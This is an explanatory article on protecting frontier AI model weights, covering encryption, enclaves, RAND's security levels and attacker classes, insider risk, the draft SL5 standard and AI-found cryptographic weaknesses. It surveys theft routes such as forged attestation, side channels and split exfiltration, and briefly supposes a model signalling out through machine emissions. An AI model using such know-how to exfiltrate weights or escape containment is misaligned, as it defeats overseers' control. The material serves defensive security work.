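# Whether frontier AI models could defeat strong cryptography and physical security, and what that means for stolen or deployed model weights

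## Model weights and how they are protected

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in a fixed order and turns the result back into text. The order of the operations is the model's architecture, which takes a modest amount of code to write. When one model is capable and another with the same architecture is useless, the difference lies almost entirely in their weights. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, mostly keep the weights secret, using encryption, security features in chips and guarded buildings. AI models have become good at finding faults in software and, more recently, weaknesses in cryptographic methods, which raises the question of whether they could help an attacker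 get past these protections.

### The file and what a copy allows

In November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at any one time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At two bytes per weight, they fill 5.6 terabytes. Developers often round each weight to half a byte, which slightly reduces quality and shrinks the file to 1.4 terabytes. The previous version, Kimi K3, has the same number of weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). A file that size fits on one portable drive and would take about three and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second.

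The size of the weights still helps the defender somewhat. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard work on the subject, the American research organisation RAND suggested limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a file the size of Kimi K3 would take about 445 years. But a thief may not need the whole file. A coarsely rounded copy works nearly as well, and if a model uses only part of its weights at a time, a quarter of them might be enough to give dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advised defenders to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the real one.

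Most people use AI models without having access to the weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so the developer can filter and log requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers without these controls, and can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. RAND counted only two other things a thief would need, computing power and the model's architecture. It put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) in 2024, and a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Training a comparable model from scratch is far more expensive, with reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

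A developer also can't take back a leaked copy. By 2024 RAND knew of one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models, and pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Defence is feasible because the weights form a single digital object, which a company can keep on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) contrasts the weights with the know-how behind a model, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

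### Stored, moving and in use

A symmetric cipher protects the weights while they are stored on disk. It scrambles the data with a key, which is a long random number, and the same key unscrambles it. The usual choice is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2001. RAND recommended keys of at least 128 bits even for the lowest of its five security levels for model weights, and 256 bits from the second level up.

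Encryption reduces what the owner must keep secret from terabytes of data to a key of 16 or 32 bytes, so the security of the weights depends heavily on where that key is kept. Organisations keep keys in a key management system, a separate service that releases them only to users and programs that can prove their identity. Stronger versions hold the key inside a dedicated chip that encrypts and decrypts on request and never reveals the key. A cap on outgoing data helps protect the weights but does not protect a key this small, because an attacker who already has the encrypted file needs only a fraction of a second of connection to get the key out.

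When the weights travel between machines, the two ends need a shared key that they can't simply send over the connection. Public-key cryptography lets them agree on one. Each machine picks a private key, computes a public key from it and sends the public key to the other. Each then combines its own private key with the public key it received, and both get the same secret number. An eavesdropper sees both public keys but would have to work backwards to a private one, so the method is secure only if that is too slow to do. The machines then use the shared secret as the key of a symmetric cipher, which is much faster than public-key cryptography on large files. An eavesdropper can also record the encrypted traffic and decrypt it years later if someone finds a way to break the encryption. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest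 security level, calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers in series on every link between sites, so that a fault in one product does not expose the traffic.

The same family of methods provides digital signatures. The holder of a private key computes a signature from a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder signed exactly that file. Computers use signatures to block software that its supposed maker never approved.

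Weights are hardest to protect while a model is running, because the chip normally needs the unencrypted numbers to compute an answer. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, finds it too immature for frontier-scale models. A running model's weights are therefore readable inside a processor or its memory, and on an ordinary server an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's privileges, could read them there.

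Chip makers offer a hardware protection called confidential computing. The processor sets aside an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the operating system can't read and in which the usual debugging tools don't work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how keys fused into the hardware encrypt whatever leaves the processor, such as data going to memory. Large models run mostly on accelerators, which are separate chips specialised for the arithmetic these models use, so the protection has to cover the accelerators and their connection to the main processor too.

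Attestation lets the owner of the weights check that a remote machine really has an enclave. As the machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads and signs the result. A remote party can then compare the signed fingerprints with the ones it expects. The signature can be trusted only if the signing key is safe. All these checks depend on a key and code fixed in the chip, which are called its root of trust. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a design in which the weights stay encrypted everywhere except in one small loading program, and a keyserver releases the decryption key only after checking that program's attestation.

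This protection can fail at a single step. An attacker who extracts the signing key from one genuine chip may be able to forge an attestation, and the keyserver would then release the decryption key to an impostor. Anthropic also acknowledged that not all accelerators supported confidential computing yet and that it would rely on its data-centre providers for physical security in the meantime. Thiergart and colleagues regard the compute cores as attractive targets for physical attack because the data there has to be unencrypted, and researchers have already broken some commercial enclaves with physical attacks.

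### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure the strength of a method in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps in the best known attack. For a good symmetric cipher, that attack is roughly to try every key. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A machine that tested 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second would need about 10<sup>13</sup> years to try them all, some 800 times the age of the universe. The same machine could try every 64-bit key in about 18 seconds, and each additional bit would double that time.

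Public-key methods provide fewer bits of security than the length of their keys, because there are much better attacks than guessing the key. RSA, a common public-key method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into primes, and cryptographers have long rated a 3,072-bit RSA key at only about 128 bits of security.

All such figures reflect only the attacks that people know about. Nobody has proved that faster attacks are impossible, either for AES or for the problems behind public-key cryptography. A general proof for the public-key problems would also prove that P differs from NP, which is an unsolved Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Confidence in these methods comes from years of failed attempts by experts to break them, and a new discovery can only lower a method's rating. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) cites SIKE, a candidate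 for post-quantum cryptography (public-key methods meant to withstand quantum computers) that turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. The post also reports that Anthropic's model cut the expected number of steps to recover a key from the smallest version of another candidate, HAWK, from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>. The key length was unchanged, but the best known attack now needed 67 million times less work.

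AES deserves more confidence than either because it has had 25 years of public scrutiny. But that scrutiny came from people, whose time and ideas are limited, so it is unclear how well it predicts what a capable AI model would find.

### Four routes to protected weights

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories. Most of them follow one of four routes, which require different skills.

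Breaking the mathematics means finding a fast attack on the cipher, the key agreement or the signature scheme itself. This takes research-level mathematics and sometimes a great deal of computing power. The attacker can work from published specifications, far from the target and without alerting anyone, and one success affects everybody who uses the method. An attacker who breaks the cipher still has to get hold of the encrypted file, while breaking the key agreement makes recorded traffic readable. Breaking the signature scheme would let the attacker pass off their own software as the developer's, and machines that check for the developer's signature would run it. Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012 and one of RAND's examples, did something close to this. It exploited a weakness in MD5, an old method for fingerprinting files, to pass as Microsoft software.

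Attackers exploit software faults far more often than they break the mathematics of encryption. Even a sound cipher runs inside code that can contain mistakes. Anthropic found that the flaws its model Claude Mythos Preview first uncovered in major cryptographic libraries were errors in the code, not in the algorithms. An attacker must read a lot of code, find a mistake and turn it into a working intrusion. Encryption then no longer protects the data, because the system treats the intruder as a legitimate program and decrypts the data for them. Attackers can also exploit faulty settings, which takes less skill. In 2023 Microsoft's own AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, more than twenty times the size of Kimi K3. Defenders can usually repair a known software fault quickly, whereas replacing a broken cryptographic standard takes years.

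Attacking the hardware requires someone to be physically present, usually with equipment and a knowledge of electronics. Such attacks range from robbery, as when masked thieves robbed a Chicago data centre in 2007, to side-channel attacks, which deduce a key from a chip's power use, radio emissions or sound. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks are for different attackers. The tools can be cheap. A USB cable sold publicly for $180 can give its owner full remote control of a device. An AI model could plan a hardware attack or interpret the measurements, but a person or robot would still have to handle the equipment. The exceptions are side channels that a program on the same machine can observe, which are closer to software attacks.

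Attackers can also exploit people, by tricking an employee out of a password, bribing or blackmailing one, or getting an accomplice hired. These attacks depend on persuasion, money and patience. Encryption does not stop someone whose job includes access to the key. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk. RAND cites a US Defense Department report, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of exfiltrating data, people around them had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

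Real operations combine these categories of attack. A bribed technician may plug in a device that exploits a software fault, and a tampered component from a supplier can carry malicious code or a malicious chip. RAND's list also includes distillation, which means training an imitation on a model's answers, but this produces different weights rather than copying the protected ones. RAND's main conclusion was that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others. An attacker will tend to take the easiest route, so AI that makes one route easier changes the overall risk only if that route was already among the easiest or becomes one of them.

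### Stolen, deployed and published weights

How much each route matters depends on who has the machine. When the weights are in the developer's own data centre, a thief has to get in, copy a very large file and get it out, preferably unnoticed, while guards and monitoring software watch for this. All the protections described so far are meant to prevent the copying and have no effect once the thief has readable weights.

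Developers also deploy weights on machines that others control, such as a customer's own servers or those of a cloud company. The chip maker NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes an arrangement in which the developer ships the weights encrypted and a key-release authority sends the key only to an enclave with a valid attestation. The operator of the machine can then run the model or switch it off, but cannot read the weights. NVIDIA excludes side channels and physical attack from what the arrangement protects against. This exclusion matters because the operator owns the building and can take the machine apart unobserved and without hurry. Attacking the hardware is therefore the obvious route for an operator, though it is perhaps the most difficult one against a guarded data centre.

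Published weights don't need to be stolen, because anyone may download them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is one such open-weight model, and RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. The remaining limits are legal and practical. Willison reported that the licence of Kimi K3 obliges large companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. That condition could be enforced in court, but it is not enforced technically. Running the model is also difficult because even the coarsely rounded version fills 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A developer who wants technical control over what people do with a published model needs that control to be in the weights themselves or in the chips that run them.

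## RAND's five security levels for model weights

Specialists usually grade the protection of weights that a developer keeps secret by the strongest attacker it would probably stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) supplied the terms they use, security levels SL1 to SL5 for defences and operational capacities OC1 to OC5 for attackers. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had already promised in voluntary policies to match their safety measures to a model's risks, but the policies had no concrete plans for security, and RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint. The draft SL5 standard takes its target from the highest level, and in 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to the know-how behind models.

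### Thirty-eight attacks and five classes of attacker

RAND (2024) divided its 38 ways of stealing weights, which it calls attack vectors, into nine categories. Four vectors involve running unauthorised code on the target's machines, and four involve abusing existing passwords or keys. Four undermine the system that controls access, for instance by breaking its encryption, and three bypass it, for instance by finding a forgotten backup. Five exploit AI software or the model's own answers. Three involve gaining access to networks or signals that should be inaccessible, seven require physical access, three go through suppliers and five go through people. RAND included a vector if its researchers found a real case, if most experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

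The operational capacities describe the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Who carries out the operation | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
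| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher at the company, who have far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate but already have access. RAND put the two together because defending against either costs about the same. The classes describe operations, so one attacker can appear in several. A capable hacker group, for example, counts as OC2 when it attacks targets indiscriminately. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

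### How likely each attack is to work

For every vector and class of attacker, RAND estimated the chance that one operation would succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent and 5 means more than 80 percent. Several of the vectors involve zero-days, which are faults that the software's maker does not yet know about.

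| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known faults that the target has not repaired | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
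| Breaking encryption or authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Penetrating secured hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct physical access to machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

These chances are for attacks on an average technology company that has only SL1 defences, plus any particular defence the attack targets, such as secured hardware. Success means getting closer to the weights, and a full theft may take several such steps. Each score is for one attempt. If an attack works 30 percent of the time and five groups try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83 percent.

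Criminals and sometimes amateurs can carry out ordinary software attacks and deception, but RAND gives attackers below OC4 a low chance of defeating encryption or secured hardware. Even a billion-dollar operation has only about an even chance of doing either, compared with a more than 80 percent chance of succeeding through bribery. Based on these estimates, an attacker would rarely start with the cryptography.

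### From a score to a security measure

RAND used the scores to decide what each level should require. It assigned measures against an attack to the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scored above 1 for that attack. One such attack is the side-channel attack, which exploits signals that leak from a machine. These signals generally carry data too slowly to transmit terabytes of weights, so an attacker would use them to steal a decryption key or a login. Researchers have extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment costing $3,000. Decades earlier, the CIA picked up signals from an Egyptian cipher machine with microphones in an office below the embassy.

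The side-channel scores for SL1 through SL5 are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so protection starts at SL4. At that level, machines holding weights must not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall bordering an untrusted space. At SL5, the equipment also adds noise and delays to its outside connections, and the time a model takes to answer must not depend on the values of its weights.

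An OC3 group with a million dollars could easily afford this equipment, so the low score must reflect the necessary expertise, the difficulty of getting close enough, and the attacker's willingness to take the risk, which RAND included in its estimates.

### What the levels require

SL1 should stop most amateurs, and a company can meet much of it by using a modern cloud provider. Guards protect the data centre, staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, and the company installs software updates within about two weeks. SL2 is meant to stop professional but opportunistic attackers. The company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and hires an outside firm to test its defences.

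SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and from this level up even authorised staff can't read the weights directly. Instead, RAND would let them use reviewed services that return only a model's answers, run their own code on a machine whose total output stays below, say, 1 percent of the weights' size per year, or work in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave. Many existing tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings don't meet this requirement because they give full access to the weights. At most 100 people may run their own code under an output limit, 50 may work in the isolated room and 20 may make copies. The company also needs two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

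At SL4, which should stop most ordinary operations by state agencies, the company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. Cables with limited bandwidth cap the outgoing data, and simple chips that cannot run arbitrary code handle requests to the model. Confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use. RAND specified that it must withstand physical attack, but in 2024 the versions for AI accelerators did not. The company also needs four independent layers of security and about 100 security staff, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of state-level hacking.

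SL5 is meant to defend against the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND proposed two ways to store weights at this level. One is a network with no outside connection, where several people must approve each transfer out and the total can't exceed 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, moving a file the size of Kimi K3 out would take 31 months. If a tenth of the file were enough to be useful, it would take only about three months, so the approvals matter as much as the monthly limit.

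The other option is a new device modelled on hardware security modules, the sealed units that hold an organisation's most valuable cryptographic keys. It would store the weights, answer requests and allow limited further training, but have no function that outputs the weights. RAND knew of no such device and left open how thousands of chips could work together on one model under this restriction. SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security, formal proofs that critical hardware works correctly, protection for executives, and a rule that nobody is ever alone with the system. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

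### Insiders and deception

Deception scores highest for weaker attackers because it is cheap and easy to repeat. RAND cites a criminal service that charges $400 a month for fake login pages, which can defeat common two-step logins. The hacking group Lapsus$, which included teenagers, used deception and stolen phone numbers to get into Microsoft, Nvidia and the login provider Okta. SL2 therefore requires physical security keys, small devices that resist this kind of trick.

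Recruiting an employee takes more patience but is less risky than people expect, because recruiters can hide who they work for. RAND describes how a spy might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that helping will slow it down, or tell one who wants the company to be more open that helping will increase transparency. A recruiter may also get an employee to copy one seemingly harmless file, then threaten to report them unless they continue. Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited through her opposition to US policy in Central America, spied inside US intelligence for well over a decade.

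States can also train agents for years before having them apply for jobs. Since employers in a field look for similar qualifications, an agent prepared for one company can often be sent to another. Such training is expensive, which explains why the score for getting an agent hired rises from 1 for a criminal syndicate to 5 for a top-priority state operation.

Insiders are a risk even where the encryption is sound. The experts told RAND that some employees, for example in legal or operations departments, may have emergency access to every relevant encryption key. An attacker who takes over such an account gets past many of the company's defences at once. SL5 forbids any way of recovering a lost key, even if that means losing data. From SL3 up, the company screens staff with access every six months and requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code. The experts disagreed sharply about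 how many people should have access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### Cryptography and secret knowledge

RAND expected only a few capable states to be able to break the encryption schemes that security systems are built on. The same attack vector also includes taking over an authority that issues digital credentials, which is more common. A working break would be expensive to develop, but each use would cost little. An attacker who had one would want to limit its use to avoid discovery, but could still easily use it 10,000 times a year.

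The definition of OC5 assumes that states have a long lead, as they have had before in cryptography. Differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes in a message alter its encrypted form, could defeat most ciphers of its day when researchers published it in the late 1980s. IBM had found it by 1974, and the US National Security Agency already knew about it then. Leads in software are shorter but still considerable. RAND cites its own 2017 study, which found that a zero-day typically stayed secret for five years after an exploit developer discovered it.

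All five levels rely on standard encryption. At the higher levels, isolation and extra layers of protection limit the damage if the encryption fails. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added post-quantum encryption and formal proofs of cryptographic code at level four of their security levels for know-how.

RAND marked seven attack vectors as ones that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password guessing and the five AI-specific attacks. It did not include breaking encryption or finding zero-days. Two years later, an AI model found a far faster attack on HAWK. HAWK was only a candidate scheme, but the result suggests that RAND's list of fast-moving attacks was too short.

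### Expert judgement and moving attackers

The scores are rough averages drawn from interviews and workshops with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. They agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about OC4 and OC5, so the estimates are least certain for the attackers that are most expensive to defend against. The study also gives inconsistent counts of the attacks that only states can carry out: eight in the text, about a dozen in the summary and nine in the table.

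RAND thought its estimates might well be too low, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND also did not test the benchmarks by attacking systems that met them. It presents the benchmarks as a rough guide and says explicitly that they are not a standard a company can certify itself against.

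A security level also depends on what attackers can do, and attackers can improve while the defence stays the same. RAND acknowledged that the feasibility of attacks could change and suspected that AI would soon help with phishing, but it did not work out how such changes would affect a security level. Its scores allow a rough estimate. For access to zero-days at scale, an OC3 group scores 2 and an OC4 operation scores 4. If an AI model let ten criminals find vulnerabilities as fast as a state agency with 100 staff, their score for this attack would rise from 2 to 4 without any increase in their budget.

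Suppose, for illustration, that the middle of each band is the chance of getting through one independent layer. Both layers of an SL3 system would have failed 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, of the time. Against the better-equipped group, both would fail 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, of the time. Four layers would reduce this to 24 percent, and eight to 6 percent. However, the real scores do not measure single layers, and a model that finds a fault in one layer may well find a similar one in the next, so extra layers could help less than these figures suggest.

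Although the company has changed nothing, its system no longer meets SL3, because it can't reliably stop criminal syndicates. One could also say that the group now counts as OC4 and the system is still SL3, but then more of the company's likely attackers would be above that level. Either way, the company now needs SL4 protection against people whom SL3 used to stop.

The change would be uneven, because a model that finds software faults does not give criminals legal cover, access to telephone networks or a spy on the company's staff. RAND acknowledged that putting all these abilities on one scale was a simplification, and AI makes that scale less accurate. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair faults in their own software before attackers exploit them. SL4 already requires a security team that can discover important zero-days, and AI could give smaller companies that ability.

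### The dispute over stopping a determined state

Some of RAND's experts thought that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to an OC5 operation, while others thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. The pessimists can point to breaches of US intelligence agencies and to Stuxnet, the malicious software that reached Iran's isolated nuclear plant at Natanz. According to press reports, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant. One expert also told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated accidentally connected to the internet about 300 times a year.

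One answer is that SL5 is a weaker standard than this objection assumes. SL1 to SL4 describe systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but RAND defined an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, so some would still succeed. RAND also assumed that the attackers have limited resources, with about 1,000 people, a billion dollars and several years. A defence that lasts that long may be enough if the model is out of date by then. However, RAND did not specify how long a defence must last, and the argument works better for commercial secrets than for safety, since a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better model appears.

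The historical record of breaches gives no success rate for attacks, because successful breaches sometimes become public while failed attacks mostly do not. RAND's best precedent for the sealed device is the protection of the master keys behind internet security certificates. In 2011, however, intruders at the certificate authorities Comodo and DigiNotar produced false certificates. RAND concedes that a sealed device does not prevent people from abusing the functions it is meant to offer. A company's own government is an even harder case, because the analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret.

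### Know-how is harder to contain

An attacker who cannot get the weights might steal the methods for making them, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. They drew on 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new, including questioning employees in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning secrets from former staff. They expect a company to meet a suitable level for its weights first, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

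A cap on outgoing data is very useful for protecting weights but does little to protect an idea that fits in a sentence. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in a phone call. Methods are also spread across many places and people, and researchers need them every day, so a company can't restrict them as easily as it can ban weights from laptops. The experts judged several attacks aimed at stealing such insights feasible even for amateurs, mostly because these attacks depend on the defender's mistakes.

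Stolen insights, such as training methods, are less useful than stolen weights at first but may be more useful later. Weights can be used immediately, while a training method requires computing power, data and skilled engineers. But a thief who has these can apply the method to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback, which made language models much easier to use. Someone who stole the technique before it was published could have used it to improve every model they trained. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

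The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that no one person has all of it. At ISL2, companies do this informally, telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 adds formal compartments, ISL4 separates them with encryption, and ISL5 bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive ones. ISL5 also includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Compartments are a heavy burden for AI research, which often combines ideas from different areas. An AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase can also undermine them by showing users material they have no right to see, so ISL4 bans coding assistants that run outside the company's own machines.

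## The SL5 standard and the security AI companies have in place

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of requirements for SL5 on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that has worked on the problem since March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set considerably lower security targets in their safety policies.

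### A draft for 2028 or 2029

About 100 people take part in the Task Force's technical work, including security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief, a former security chief of Google DeepMind and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Being listed does not mean that they endorse every requirement.

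The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US standards agency. Each entry, called a control, is a short rule with blanks for an organisation to fill in. One control requires two people to authorise certain commands, which the organisation chooses. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues emphasise commands that affect the weights or the keys protecting them. They adapt 43 controls from ten of the catalogue's families. Eleven deal with networks and encryption, nine with suppliers, and the rest with matters such as staff, purchasing and access.

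A company that met all 43 requirements in the draft would still fall short of SL5, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Later versions are meant to add ordinary measures from existing US government rules for classified systems. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

Six months is too short for much of the work. A room that blocks radio signals needs shielding in its walls, floor and ceiling, which builders should plan before construction. Chip makers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so a company that asks for a feature once the chip is on sale cannot get it in that generation. A company also needs enough people who have passed deep background checks before it can run a building that only they may enter unescorted.

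Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research. They expect such a company to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The design cuts the model off from the outside world, so it depends on this assumption.

### The enclave and the network around it

The weights are kept in a weight enclave, a group of isolated machines in a single building. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens there, including training, answering requests and studying the model's inner workings. The machines run only software that the company has tested and digitally signed. Nobody may use an interactive coding environment on them, so a researcher can't run a line of code and immediately see the result.

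The enclave is part of a larger SL5 network, which can extend to other data centres and to offices, for example in San Francisco, but has no connection to any outside network. Researchers have more freedom in this larger network than in the enclave. They and AI models working for them can run experimental code without a full human review as long as it stays in a confined machine with few privileges. To use a protected model, they send a request into the enclave and get an answer.

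Since the SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, a company can't serve customers from it. To sell access to a protected model, the company would need another copy of the weights outside the network, and a thief would target that copy. The draft standard therefore suits a model that the company uses only internally.

The draft requires two encryption devices in series on every link, including those between sites. Both devices must meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. When traffic from an enclave leaves the secured area, it must also run through hardened pipes with alarms. US rules for secure government rooms require such pipes only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires them for encrypted traffic too. One of the main open questions Thiergart and colleagues list is whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a capable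 state.

Enclaves at different sites must not connect to each other directly. To move more data out of an enclave than its outgoing limit allows, a company must carry the data on encrypted drives. These rules are a serious problem for training one model at several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model itself. As a speculative example, the draft suggests training in which the sites synchronise once a day by exchanging drives.

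### Buildings and people

The rules for buildings come from ICD 705, the US directive for rooms in which intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive information. All SL5 network equipment is kept in such rooms, which the draft calls Red Zones. Their walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that muffles sound, and they have no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and separate power equipment prevents anyone from learning about the computations by measuring the power supply. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. People enter through two interlocking doors that admit one person at a time. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers.

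The racks that hold the machines inside the enclave need their own shielding. It must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. The shielding guards against side-channel attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also consider it possible that an advanced model could send messages by deliberately varying the machines' emissions.

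The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Applicants fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But a private company can't search government records as an intelligence agency can, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor employees. Thiergart and colleagues therefore leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help. The draft also allows the company's own security chief to sign the approval for a building, and they ask whether such an approval adds much security.

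### If the cryptography failed

Several of these protections would fail or weaken if an attacker could break the encryption or forge the signatures they use, but others do not depend on cryptography.

| Protection | Depends on cryptography? | What would remain after a break |
|---|---|---|
| Links between sites | Yes | Hardened pipes and alarms around enclave traffic |
| Drives that carry weights | Yes | The people and containers guarding the drive |
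| Approval of software in the enclave | Yes, on signatures | Isolation from outside networks, and the limit on outgoing data |
| Proof that a chip is genuine | Yes, on signatures | Inspection of chips and suppliers |
| Connections between chips | Yes | The building, since a spy would have to tap them inside it |
| Limit on outgoing data | No | The whole protection |
| Walls, shielding and interlocking doors | No | The whole protection |
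| Staff screening and the two-person rule | Mostly no | All of it, except where software enforces the second approval |

Using two encryption devices from different suppliers does not help if both rely on the same mathematical method and someone breaks it. The draft leaves the choice of methods largely to other government standards and does not mention post-quantum cryptography.

A spy who broke the link encryption would learn more about the company's methods than about the weights, because the links carry research code, requests and answers, while the weights mostly stay in the enclave. The drives are a greater danger because they can carry the full weights past the limit on outgoing data. Forged signatures would also be serious, since they could let an attacker run their own software next to the weights. The attacker would still have to get that software into the isolated network and then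 get the weights out.

### Limits on outgoing data

The limit on outgoing data is the draft's last defence against copying, and it is meant to work even if nobody notices the theft. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes. Copying it out would take about 4.4 hours at one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second, it would take about 185 days, and the company would have that long to discover the intruder.

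One megabit per second still carries about 20,000 words of text per second, which is enough for a research team but not for a popular product. Sending ten words a second to a million people at once takes roughly 480 megabits per second, and at that rate the 2 terabytes of weights could be stolen in a little over nine hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the answers that have to leave, and that otherwise the company needs a different protection.

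Companies can keep the necessary traffic small by moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, sending out summaries of results, or removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The protected model can also write only the plan of an experiment, and a less capable model outside the enclave can carry it out.

The limit on outgoing data has to be enforced in hardware, because an intruder with enough privileges could change a software setting. It also has to apply to the total leaving by all routes, because a thief with access to three enclaves holding the same model could take a third of the file from each.

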